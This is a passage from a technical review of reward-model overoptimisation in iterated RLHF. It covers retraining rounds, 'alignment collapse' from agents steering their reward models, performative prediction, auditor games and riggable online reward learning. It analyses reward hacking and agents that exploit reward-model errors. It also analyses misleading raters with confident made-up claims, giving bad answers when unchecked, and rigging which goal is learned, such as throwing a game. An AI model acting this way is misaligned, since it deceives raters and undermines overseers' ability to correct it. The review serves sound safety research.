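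5. They decide what the agent will optimise, which can be the newest reward model alone or a combination of all $k$.
6. They choose where to restart the agent and train it with PPO. It can restart from the initial model, from the previous agent, or from a mixture of earlier weights.

The reward model stays frozen during the last step, unlike in methods that update it inside the training run.

Gao and colleagues had used their curve to predict what such rounds could achieve. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, and assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total gain is then

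$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With the constants used above, one round of length 7.39 gains nothing, while four rounds of length 1.85 gain about 5.1 in total. The highest possible gain from $k$ rounds is $k$ times that from one, so every new round would add as much as the first. This cannot hold indefinitely, partly because the slope of the curve becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so the formula must fail for very short rounds.

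### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tested the retraining rounds experimentally. The agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to supply the preferences and measure the results.

In each round, Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the agent for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the agent on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds per method with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had four. Running one seed of a configuration took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model.

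The KL penalty was only 0.0001, a hundredth of the small penalty that Coste and colleagues needed with their ensembles. An agent 200 nats from its reference model loses 0.02 points of reward on average. The agents could therefore move very far from the reference model, which made this a severe test of the reward models.

After one round, the agent's gold score fell below zero once it was more than about 200 nats from the initial model. The zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, so the sign means little, but the fall is a clear case of overoptimisation. After four rounds, agents restarted from the initial model kept positive gold scores at the same distances, whichever preference data the engineers had kept. With pooled data, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, and the agent earned a higher gold score for a given KL divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds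 instead of staying equal as in the simple formula, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which training reinforces most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, after rescaling both to mean zero and variance one. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which in theory is zero when the two distributions match. It fell as the agent's outputs grew closer to the reward model's training data and rose again as they moved past it. The rise was fastest in the first round but occurred in all four. This supports the explanation that a reward model is reliable near its training data, and that retraining extends the reliable region but still leaves the model unreliable beyond it.

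However, the measure does not compare the two scores of each individual answer, so a proxy that gave the best answers the lowest scores could still match the gold distribution perfectly. In the final round, the discrepancy stayed low for reward models trained only on the newest data, but reward models trained on pooled data led to better agents.

### Which preference data to keep

Pooling all the preference data gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds did slightly better than using the newest dataset alone. It made little difference whether the sample contained every prompt once or repeated some and left out others.

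The amount of data explains only part of this. A reward model trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, but it resisted overoptimisation much better because it was trained on answers from an agent that had already trained against a reward model, including answers that exploited that model's errors.

Pooling adds answers from earlier rounds to the newest ones. In this comparison the agent restarted from the initial model each round, so it again produced some answers like those in the older datasets before reaching new kinds. A reward model trained only on the newest answers may no longer have ranked the older kinds accurately. But by the fourth round the pooled dataset also had four times as many comparisons as the newest dataset alone, and more data usually reduces overoptimisation. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the initial model's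 answers would have helped separate the two effects, but the study did not include one.

Pooling requires no extra labels, which are normally the main expense. Every option needs 4,000 new labels over four rounds. Pooling only increases the amount of reward model training. If each round makes one pass through its data, the total over the four rounds rises from 4,000 comparisons to $1{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 4{,}000 = 10{,}000$.

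Importance weighting can also let old comparisons stand in for new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (Ackermann et al.) applies it to reward models. As with off-policy critics, a comparison gets more weight the more probable its two answers have become under the current agent. This focuses the reward model's training on answers the current agent is more likely to give, without any new labels, but it cannot supply comparisons of answers that nobody has sampled. When the agent's KL divergence from the initial model is 200 nats, its answers are typically around $e^{200}$ times as probable under the agent as under the initial model, so the original dataset will contain almost nothing like them.

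### Combining reward models from different rounds

Engineers can carry over the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights gave no clear improvement over using the newest model. Averaging scores requires running up to four reward models during training, while averaging weights requires only one.

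Unlike the ensemble Coste and colleagues built, this one has members trained on different data. The first was trained only on the initial model's answers, and the agent in the fourth round may write very different ones. Averaging the first member's score with those of models trained in later rounds can bring back errors that those rounds had corrected.

The 160-million-parameter reward models did better with every method, and averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved the most. By the fourth round, both nearly matched pooling the data. Larger models probably judge unfamiliar answers more accurately, which makes the older members of the ensemble more useful.

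### Where to restart the agent

Restarting from the initial model was the most robust choice. It discards whatever the agent learned in the previous round, including any behaviors that exploited the old reward model. The new reward model retains the improvement because it was trained on comparisons of the previous agent's answers. But the agent also has to relearn its good behaviors, so its progress in each round is limited to what one training run can achieve.

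When training continued from the previous agent, with preference data sampled from all rounds, the agent overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The same data produced steady improvement when the agent restarted from the initial model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that the agent's answers had become too uniform. PPO learns by comparing the rewards of different answers, so an agent learns little when its answers are nearly identical. Comparisons between such similar answers also provide little information for training the next reward model.

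This arrangement was also the closest to Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, in which the distances add up. But the formula's benefit comes from keeping each round short. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a round of length 10 loses about 1.5 points, and four such rounds lose about 6. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so their result does not rule out continuing from the previous agent if training stops before the gold score peaks. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop because engineers have no gold score to watch.

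The mixed option moves the previous round's starting weights part of the way towards the weights that training produced:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the previous agent, and a smaller value undoes part of its training. This method improved steadily over the rounds and benefited greatly from the larger reward model, but it always performed slightly worse than a full restart. It also did not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly.

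### Whether the rounds settle

Wolf and colleagues connect these rounds to performative prediction, the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. A reward model changes its own data because the agent trained on it writes the answers for the next comparisons. The researchers call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the resulting agent's answers would produce the same reward model.

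A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that repeated retraining approaches a single stable model, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a fixed factor each round, if two conditions hold. The training loss must be smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a certain amount), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the second condition. If two styles of summary have almost equal scores, a slight change in the reward model can reverse their order and lead the agent to switch style completely. The loss of a neural network is not normally strongly convex either. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that iterated RLHF will settle, although it may do so in practice.

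### Small models and a perfect rater

Wolf and colleagues defend their choice of a small agent by citing the earlier finding that agent size hardly affected the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But that finding came from training against a frozen reward model, and does not show how agents of different sizes behave over repeated rounds. Reward model size did matter, since more than doubling it brought the ensembles close to pooling. The ranking of the methods may change again with much larger models.

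The simulated rater is a more serious limitation. The gold model's labels do not vary with fatigue or changing standards, as human labels can, and this experiment left out the 25% label noise that Coste and colleagues had used. Above all, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the final agent, so the labels were correct by definition. The experiment shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its rater, but not whether the rater's judgments match the intended objective. Errors that human labellers miss can pass into each new reward model, and pooling keeps the mistaken labels in the training data for every later round.

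## How the agent's outputs steer the next reward model

In iterated RLHF the agent's answers become training data for the next reward model, so a change in the agent also changes its later rewards. PPO leaves this effect out because it treats the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the part of the gradient that PPO omits. They argue that without it the agent can drift towards worse answers while engineers keep retraining the reward model, and this happens in their simulations even with perfectly accurate labels.

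### The agent moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and another (the follower) responds to it. Gauthier and colleagues make the agent the leader and the reward model the follower. An agent with parameters $\theta$ writes answers, raters label them, and engineers train the reward model's weights $\phi$ until they fit the labels as well as they can. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the resulting weights, the leader's problem is

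$$\max_\theta\ F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's training loss on the agent's answers. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. It assumes timescale separation, since the reward model must nearly converge between the agent's updates. The agent is the "leader" only in the sense that its objective takes the reward model's response into account, which does not require the agent to plan ahead.

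The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two earlier methods with the same order of play. STA-RLHF nests one optimisation inside the other, while SPAC updates both parts on a single timescale.

### The steering term

The chain rule splits the leader's gradient in two:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

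PPO and similar algorithms estimate the first term, the ordinary policy gradient. The second term, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the agent's reward by the agent's effect on those weights.

The remaining unknown is $d\phi^*/d\theta$. A fully trained reward model sits at a minimum of its loss, so $\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

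$$\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}\;\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

The last step requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex in $\phi$, which guarantees invertibility and ensures that there is only one minimum.

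A small example shows what goes wrong without the steering term. Suppose that summaries differ only in their number of details $\theta$, and that true quality is $4\theta - \theta^2$. Two details are best, and further ones crowd out the main point. The reward model cannot represent this because it awards a fixed $\phi$ points per detail, for a score of $\phi\theta$. Training it on accurate labels for the agent's current summaries gives $\phi^* = 4 - \theta$, which scores those summaries correctly.

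The ordinary gradient is $\phi^*$, because each extra detail appears to earn $\phi^*$ points. The agent should stop at two details, but the next one still earns 2 points from the reward model. The agent keeps adding details, and engineers keep lowering $\phi$, until $\theta = 4$, where the summary is worth nothing, the same as a blank page. The steering term is $\theta \times d\phi^*/d\theta = -\theta$. Adding it to the ordinary gradient, $\phi^* = 4 - \theta$, gives $4 - 2\theta$, which is the slope of true quality and reaches zero at two details.

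At every step the reward model scored the agent's current summaries correctly but misjudged slightly different ones. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse: an agent that ignores its effect on retraining ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. They describe retraining as reinforcing those errors, but their informal account also covers a case closer to the example, in which engineers correct each overestimate only after the agent has moved on to another.

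### Influence functions and the effective reward

The steering term becomes easier to interpret when it is broken down by answer. Suppose engineers counted one answer slightly more heavily in the training data and retrained the reward model. An influence function gives the direction and rate at which the weights would move:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that one answer, and $-\nabla_\phi \ell$ is the change in weights that would fit it better. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the change in directions where moving the weights would worsen the fit to the other answers.

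An agent that becomes more likely to write an answer also gives it a larger share of the reward model's training data. The steering term therefore works like an ordinary policy gradient with an extra reward for each answer, and the two rewards add up to an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g \cdot \mathcal{I}(x,y)$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, averaged over the agent's answers. Moving the parameters in this direction raises the agent's average score fastest. An answer earns a bonus if giving it more weight in the reward model's training would raise that average.

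Computing $H^{-1}$ is infeasible for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix, replace $\bar g$ with the answer's own gradient, and use the current weights in place of the fully retrained ones. If the reward model trains on the squared error $\tfrac12(r - U)^2$, where $U$ is the answer's label, the bonus simplifies to

$$-(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

The squared gradient norm measures how strongly a training step on an answer changes that answer's score. Foresighted policy optimisation adds this norm to the agent's objective as a correction, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient.

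The simplified correction never raises the reward of an overrated answer, because a squared norm cannot be negative. The exact bonus can raise it when training the reward model to score that answer lower also raises the model's scores for other answers through shared weights.

### Why the correction needs sound labels

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 8, but its true label is 5 and its squared gradient norm is 0.5. With a correction strength of 1, the correction is $-(8-5)\times 0.5 = -1.5$, so the effective reward is 6.5. Summary B has a score of 7 and a true label of 7, so its correction is zero. Standard training favours A, but with the correction the agent learns to favour B.

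Now suppose A contains a confident, made-up claim that misleads the rater into labeling A a 9. The correction becomes $-(8-9)\times 0.5 = +0.5$, and A's effective reward rises to 8.5. A's lead over B grows from 1 point to 1.5, so foresight now strengthens the incentive to mislead the rater.

The formula depends on true quality only through the label. In the example with details, a rater who is too easily impressed might give labels of $6\theta - \theta^2$. The full gradient then leads to three details, where the label is highest. Two would be better, but three is still much better than the six at which the ordinary gradient would stop. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, telling people what they seem to want to hear, as an optimal strategy for an agent that can steer its reward model into overestimates. That description fits the case of the misled rater better than their general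 description of the optimal agent as self-correcting does.

They also propose a lookahead version that does not need the label when the agent chooses an answer. A training step on an answer changes its score by roughly the learning rate times the correction, so the agent can use the change in score between the last two versions of the reward model in place of the correction. If the last update lowered an answer's score, the agent treats the answer as overrated. The labels still determined that update, so errors by a misled rater affect this version too.

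For comparisons between pairs of answers, the reward model's overconfidence replaces $r - U$. If the reward model gives one answer an 88% chance of winning but raters prefer it only 60% of the time, the overconfidence is 0.28.

### A simulation and a small language model

In the main simulation, each answer was a list of ten numbers. True quality peaked at 10 at a single target point and fell in every direction, to about 0.8 at the origin. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 iterations, standard training first moved the agent towards the target and then let it drift away. With the correction, the agent converged on the target, and the result held across five random seeds. This version computed the correction from the true quality of each answer, which nobody would know in practice.

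Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 500 steps. At each step the agent wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original model, called the oracle, stood in for human raters. The reward model learned from the oracle's preference between the chosen answer and one the oracle had written.

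Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained agents' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the oracle's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
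| Correction using the oracle's preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

If a tie counts as half a win, the first two rates fall to 61.3% and 52.5%. The larger gain could be explained without steering, because the agent that achieved it chose its training answers using the oracle's preferences directly, while the standard agent had access to them only through the reward model. A control that used the oracle's preferences to choose answers without the steering formula would show how much of the gain comes from this extra information.

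The lookahead comparison is fairer but much weaker. Its one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and the two-sided value would be about 0.057. Both values reflect only the variation between questions, and all the agents came from training runs with a single random seed. Still, the lookahead estimate agreed with the oracle on whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident for about 93% of candidate answers.

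The oracle is another reason for caution, because it rated an answer by how probable the original model found its words, which is a poor substitute for a person judging whether the answer is true. The judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, and the agent that used the oracle's preferences sometimes declined to answer ordinary questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use. All three agents scored about 49% on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. None of the comparisons included the untrained model, so the test does not show that standard training made the model worse.

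This experiment trained only the last layer of the reward model, which made the gradients fast enough to compute for the whole test to run on a laptop in about ten hours. The results therefore provide little evidence about large reward models that train all their weights. The small network from the simulation also violated the assumption of strong convexity. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during training, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with $H^{-1}$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

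### Why iterated RLHF improved instead

Wolf and colleagues found narrower gaps between proxy and gold scores over four rounds of retraining, which seems to contradict the collapse in the simulation. Further runs of the simulation explain much of the difference. Increasing the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse under standard training, without any steering correction. With the small reward model, keeping the last 500 answers, which cover 100 iterations, did not reliably help, but keeping every answer let the model guide the agent close to the target.

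This agrees with Wolf and colleagues, who found an advantage in pooling every round's comparisons. They also restarted the agent from the initial model each round, whereas Gauthier and colleagues let its drift carry over from one round to the next.

The summariser with a variable number of details shows how capacity and old data can work together. Suppose the reward model has a second weight, so that its score is $a\theta + b\theta^2$, and its training data retains the labels for summaries with one and two details, which are 3 and 4. The only weights that fit both labels are $a = 4$ and $b = -1$. These reproduce true quality everywhere, so the agent has no errors to exploit, new answers no longer move the weights, and the steering term vanishes. Both the second weight and the second label are necessary, because a model with one weight could not produce the right curve from any amount of old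 data, and a single label would leave many two-weight curves that fit, most of them wrong elsewhere.

The labels were correct by definition in both sets of experiments, so label quality cannot explain why one set showed collapse and the other improvement. If the labels came from humans, a larger reward model with a complete history could also learn the raters' mistakes more accurately.

### Stable points that are not good points

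Retraining can also settle down at a bad result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguished the performative stability that Wolf and colleagues discuss from performative optimality. Let $D(\phi)$ be the data that result from using a model with weights $\phi$. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would produce:

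$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\phi), \qquad \phi_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\,\ell(z;\phi)$$

Retraining optimises the weights on fixed data, so it can only find stable models. The convergence theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards by at least $c$, its gradient changes at a rate of at most $s$ as the weights or the data change, and the data move by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the weights. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon s/c$. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

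Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition matters by constructing cases where one of them fails and retraining never settles. In their simplest example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and people react so that the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), even where the theorem applies, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so practitioners stop once the updates become small enough.

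A biased coin illustrates the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The prediction affects the coin, so the true probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.2\,\theta X$. Retraining from $\theta = 0$ moves $\theta$ to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. At that point the model predicts a 75% chance when $X = 1$, and the true chance is 75%. But the squared error is lowest at $\theta = 0.33$, where the model predicts 83% and the true chance is 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

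The two points are close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the model. This is of limited help for RLHF, because both definitions measure how well the reward model predicts labels. In the example of the summariser that drifts to four details, the reward model predicts the label of the final summary perfectly, so its loss is zero and retraining changes nothing, even though the summary is worthless. Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model in a simplified version of standard training. The agent moves only along the direction set by the initial reward model and converges to a point beyond the best one on that line.

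### Other orders of play

Treating the agent as the leader is a modelling choice. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank publishes a rule for granting loans, and applicants then adjust their finances to pass it. Here the predictive model is the leader, and its best strategy is called the performative optimum. In RLHF, the equivalent is a reward designer who leads and an agent who follows.

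Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, study this order. The designer looks for a reward whose optimal policy behaves as the designer wants, so the goal of the outer problem is good behaviour rather than a high proxy reward. The difficulty is that the follower now solves a reinforcement learning problem, which is not convex and may have several best policies. The derivative of the follower's best response then may not exist. Their solution is to drop the requirement that the policy be exactly optimal and add a penalty to the designer's objective:

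$$\min_{\psi,\,\pi}\ f(\psi,\pi) + \lambda\,\big(V^*_\psi - V^\pi_\psi\big)$$

Here $\psi$ determines the reward, $f$ measures how far the behaviour is from what the designer wants, and the bracketed term is how much less return the policy earns than the best policy for that reward. A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to optimal, and the algorithm can improve reward and policy together using only first derivatives. Shen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges.

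A third arrangement uses no reward model. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), one policy, the leader, writes an answer, and a second, the follower, reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. This can help when preferences form a cycle, which no single score can represent. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. A reward model has to rank one answer first, and the pairs in its training data determine which. The leader chooses A, which gets 40% against its strongest rival, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C, and the follower replies with C.

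*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two language models in sequence, a leader and a follower, with a payoff based on how much five frozen preference models disagree. The follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's, a mild form of timescale separation.

### A solver and a learned auditor

When an evaluator earns its own rewards, its behaviour depends on how often the agent goes wrong. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. They look for a fixed point, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

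The solver receives $r_A$ for a good answer, or for a bad one that nobody checks, and $r_M$ for a bad answer that the auditor catches. A bad answer also brings an extra benefit $\Omega$, which represents flaws in training that reward plausible guesses. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good one, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. The solver is indifferent when the expected punishment equals $\Omega$, and the auditor is indifferent when checking earns nothing on average. These two conditions give

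$$p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad p_{\text{good}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

With $\Omega = 0.5$, $r_A = 1$ and $r_M = -1$, the auditor checks 25% of answers. With $r_{\text{catch}} = 1$, $r_{\text{fp}} = 0.5$ and $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.1$, the solver gives good answers 60% of the time. Changing the punishment $r_M$ from $-1$ to $-3$ halves the checking rate to 12.5%, but the solver still gives good answers 60% of the time. Raising the reward for a catch, $r_{\text{catch}}$, from 1 to 5 increases the share of good answers to 89%.

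Training may never reach this point. If the solver behaves well, checking is wasted effort, so the auditor learns to stop. The solver can then give bad answers without punishment, which makes checking worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues show that under these conditions no pair of pure behaviours is stable, and that the two learners do not generally converge to the mixed solution. They therefore change the rewards during training to keep the solver honest and the auditor active.

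They tested this on coding problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write one test to try to expose a bug. Known tests provided an external check on whether the program was correct. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the resulting behaviour matched the designers' ranking of outcomes. That ranking put undetected errors last and preferred declining to a wrong answer. With the same amount of training, changing the rewards less often worked better, as timescale separation would suggest.

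In the adaptive version, the share of held-out samples for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Two versions with fixed rewards ended at 59.8% and 60.8%, and a solver trained without an auditor ended at 62.2%. Each result comes from a single run. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, the adaptive version submitted wrong programs for 56.8% of tasks, compared with 84.0% for the version with the simpler fixed reward. But it solved fewer tasks because it declined far more often, and by the designers' own ranking it did worse than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a balance between answering and declining that no longer suited the difficulty of the new problems.

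## Agents that can influence which reward function they learn

Under PPO, the agent influences the next reward model only as a side effect of training. But if an agent keeps learning its reward function while it acts, and its objective is the reward it will earn under whichever function it ends up with, it can gain by steering the learning. It can do this by choosing which evidence to collect or by changing the people who supply it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this incentive exists.

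### A child asking for career advice

In their framework, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record is a history $h$, and a reward function $R$ assigns every complete history a number. A learning process $\rho$ maps each history to probabilities over reward functions, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent also has a prior $\xi$, which gives the probability of each environment it might be in. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

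$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

The history determines both which reward function applies and how much reward it gives. A policy can therefore score well by making an easily satisfied reward function more likely.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The learning process stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

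Suppose first that the parents always agree, with a 50% chance that both say "banker" and a 50% chance that both say "doctor". Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled in advance. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

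The history then affects the reward function only as evidence about the environment.

Now suppose that the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The child knows this, so the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. This process is riggable, meaning that the expected reward function (the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities) depends on the agent's policy. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the expected reward function is the same for all policies.

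If the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the expected reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent helps determine the answer. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". $\eta$ would have to assign this environment the banker reward function, because the child always learns that function after hearing "banker" from the mother. By the same argument about the father, $\eta$ would have to assign it the doctor reward function instead, so no such $\eta$ exists.

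### Reversing a goal without changing the average

A chess example shows why this gap matters. The agent plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and its reward function rewards a win for the colour it plays. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will nevertheless make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

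Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. For example, if the parents' answers are independent, $\eta$ can assign $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ when both would say "banker", $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ when both would say "doctor", and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ when they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, and the average of the two cases is $R_B$.

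Processes with the same expected reward function have the same optimal policies, so the chess process has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which the agent would still throw the game. That counterpart depends partly on how the coin would have landed had the agent acted differently, which is a fact about the environment but irrelevant to what the designers want. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designers must still make sure that the agent learns from relevant facts.

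### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. In the example of the parents who always disagree, suppose that asking the mother now carries a 1-point penalty under either reward function. Under the banker function, asking her yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. Under the doctor function, the figures are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by a point in both cases, but the agent asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker after asking her with the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father.

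An agent that behaves optimally under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss on all its candidate reward functions. Not every riggable process leads the optimal agent to accept such a loss, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for each one, the candidate reward functions can be replaced, while preserving the way they mix, so that it does.

### Rewards from a world without the agent's influence

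Their remedy uses counterfactuals. Suppose that the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own. If they refer instead to the function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define

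$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent then pursues the reward function it would have learned by following $\pi_0$, whatever it actually does. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this with ordinary reward learning in a small grid containing the two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Reaching the right object gave a reward of 10 or 1, and each turn subtracted 0.1. Until it asked a parent, an agent weighted the two reward functions equally. The default policy went to the mother, so her answer set the counterfactual agent's goal and the correct goal for scoring both agents. The table gives the values of the learned policies.

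| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

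In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to ask her, even though it could already predict her answer, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids both parents, because asking would replace a mixture of reward functions that assigns the money a value of 5 with a reward function that assigns it a value of zero.

The scoring favours the counterfactual agent when the parents can disagree, because the default policy sets both that agent's goal and the standard of success. How well the remedy works therefore depends on how good the default policy is. If the father's word were correct in the independent case, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25.

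### Corrections while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this programme. They concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But designers have agents learn rewards from people largely because they cannot foresee every mistake, and they need to be able to correct the ones they discover later.

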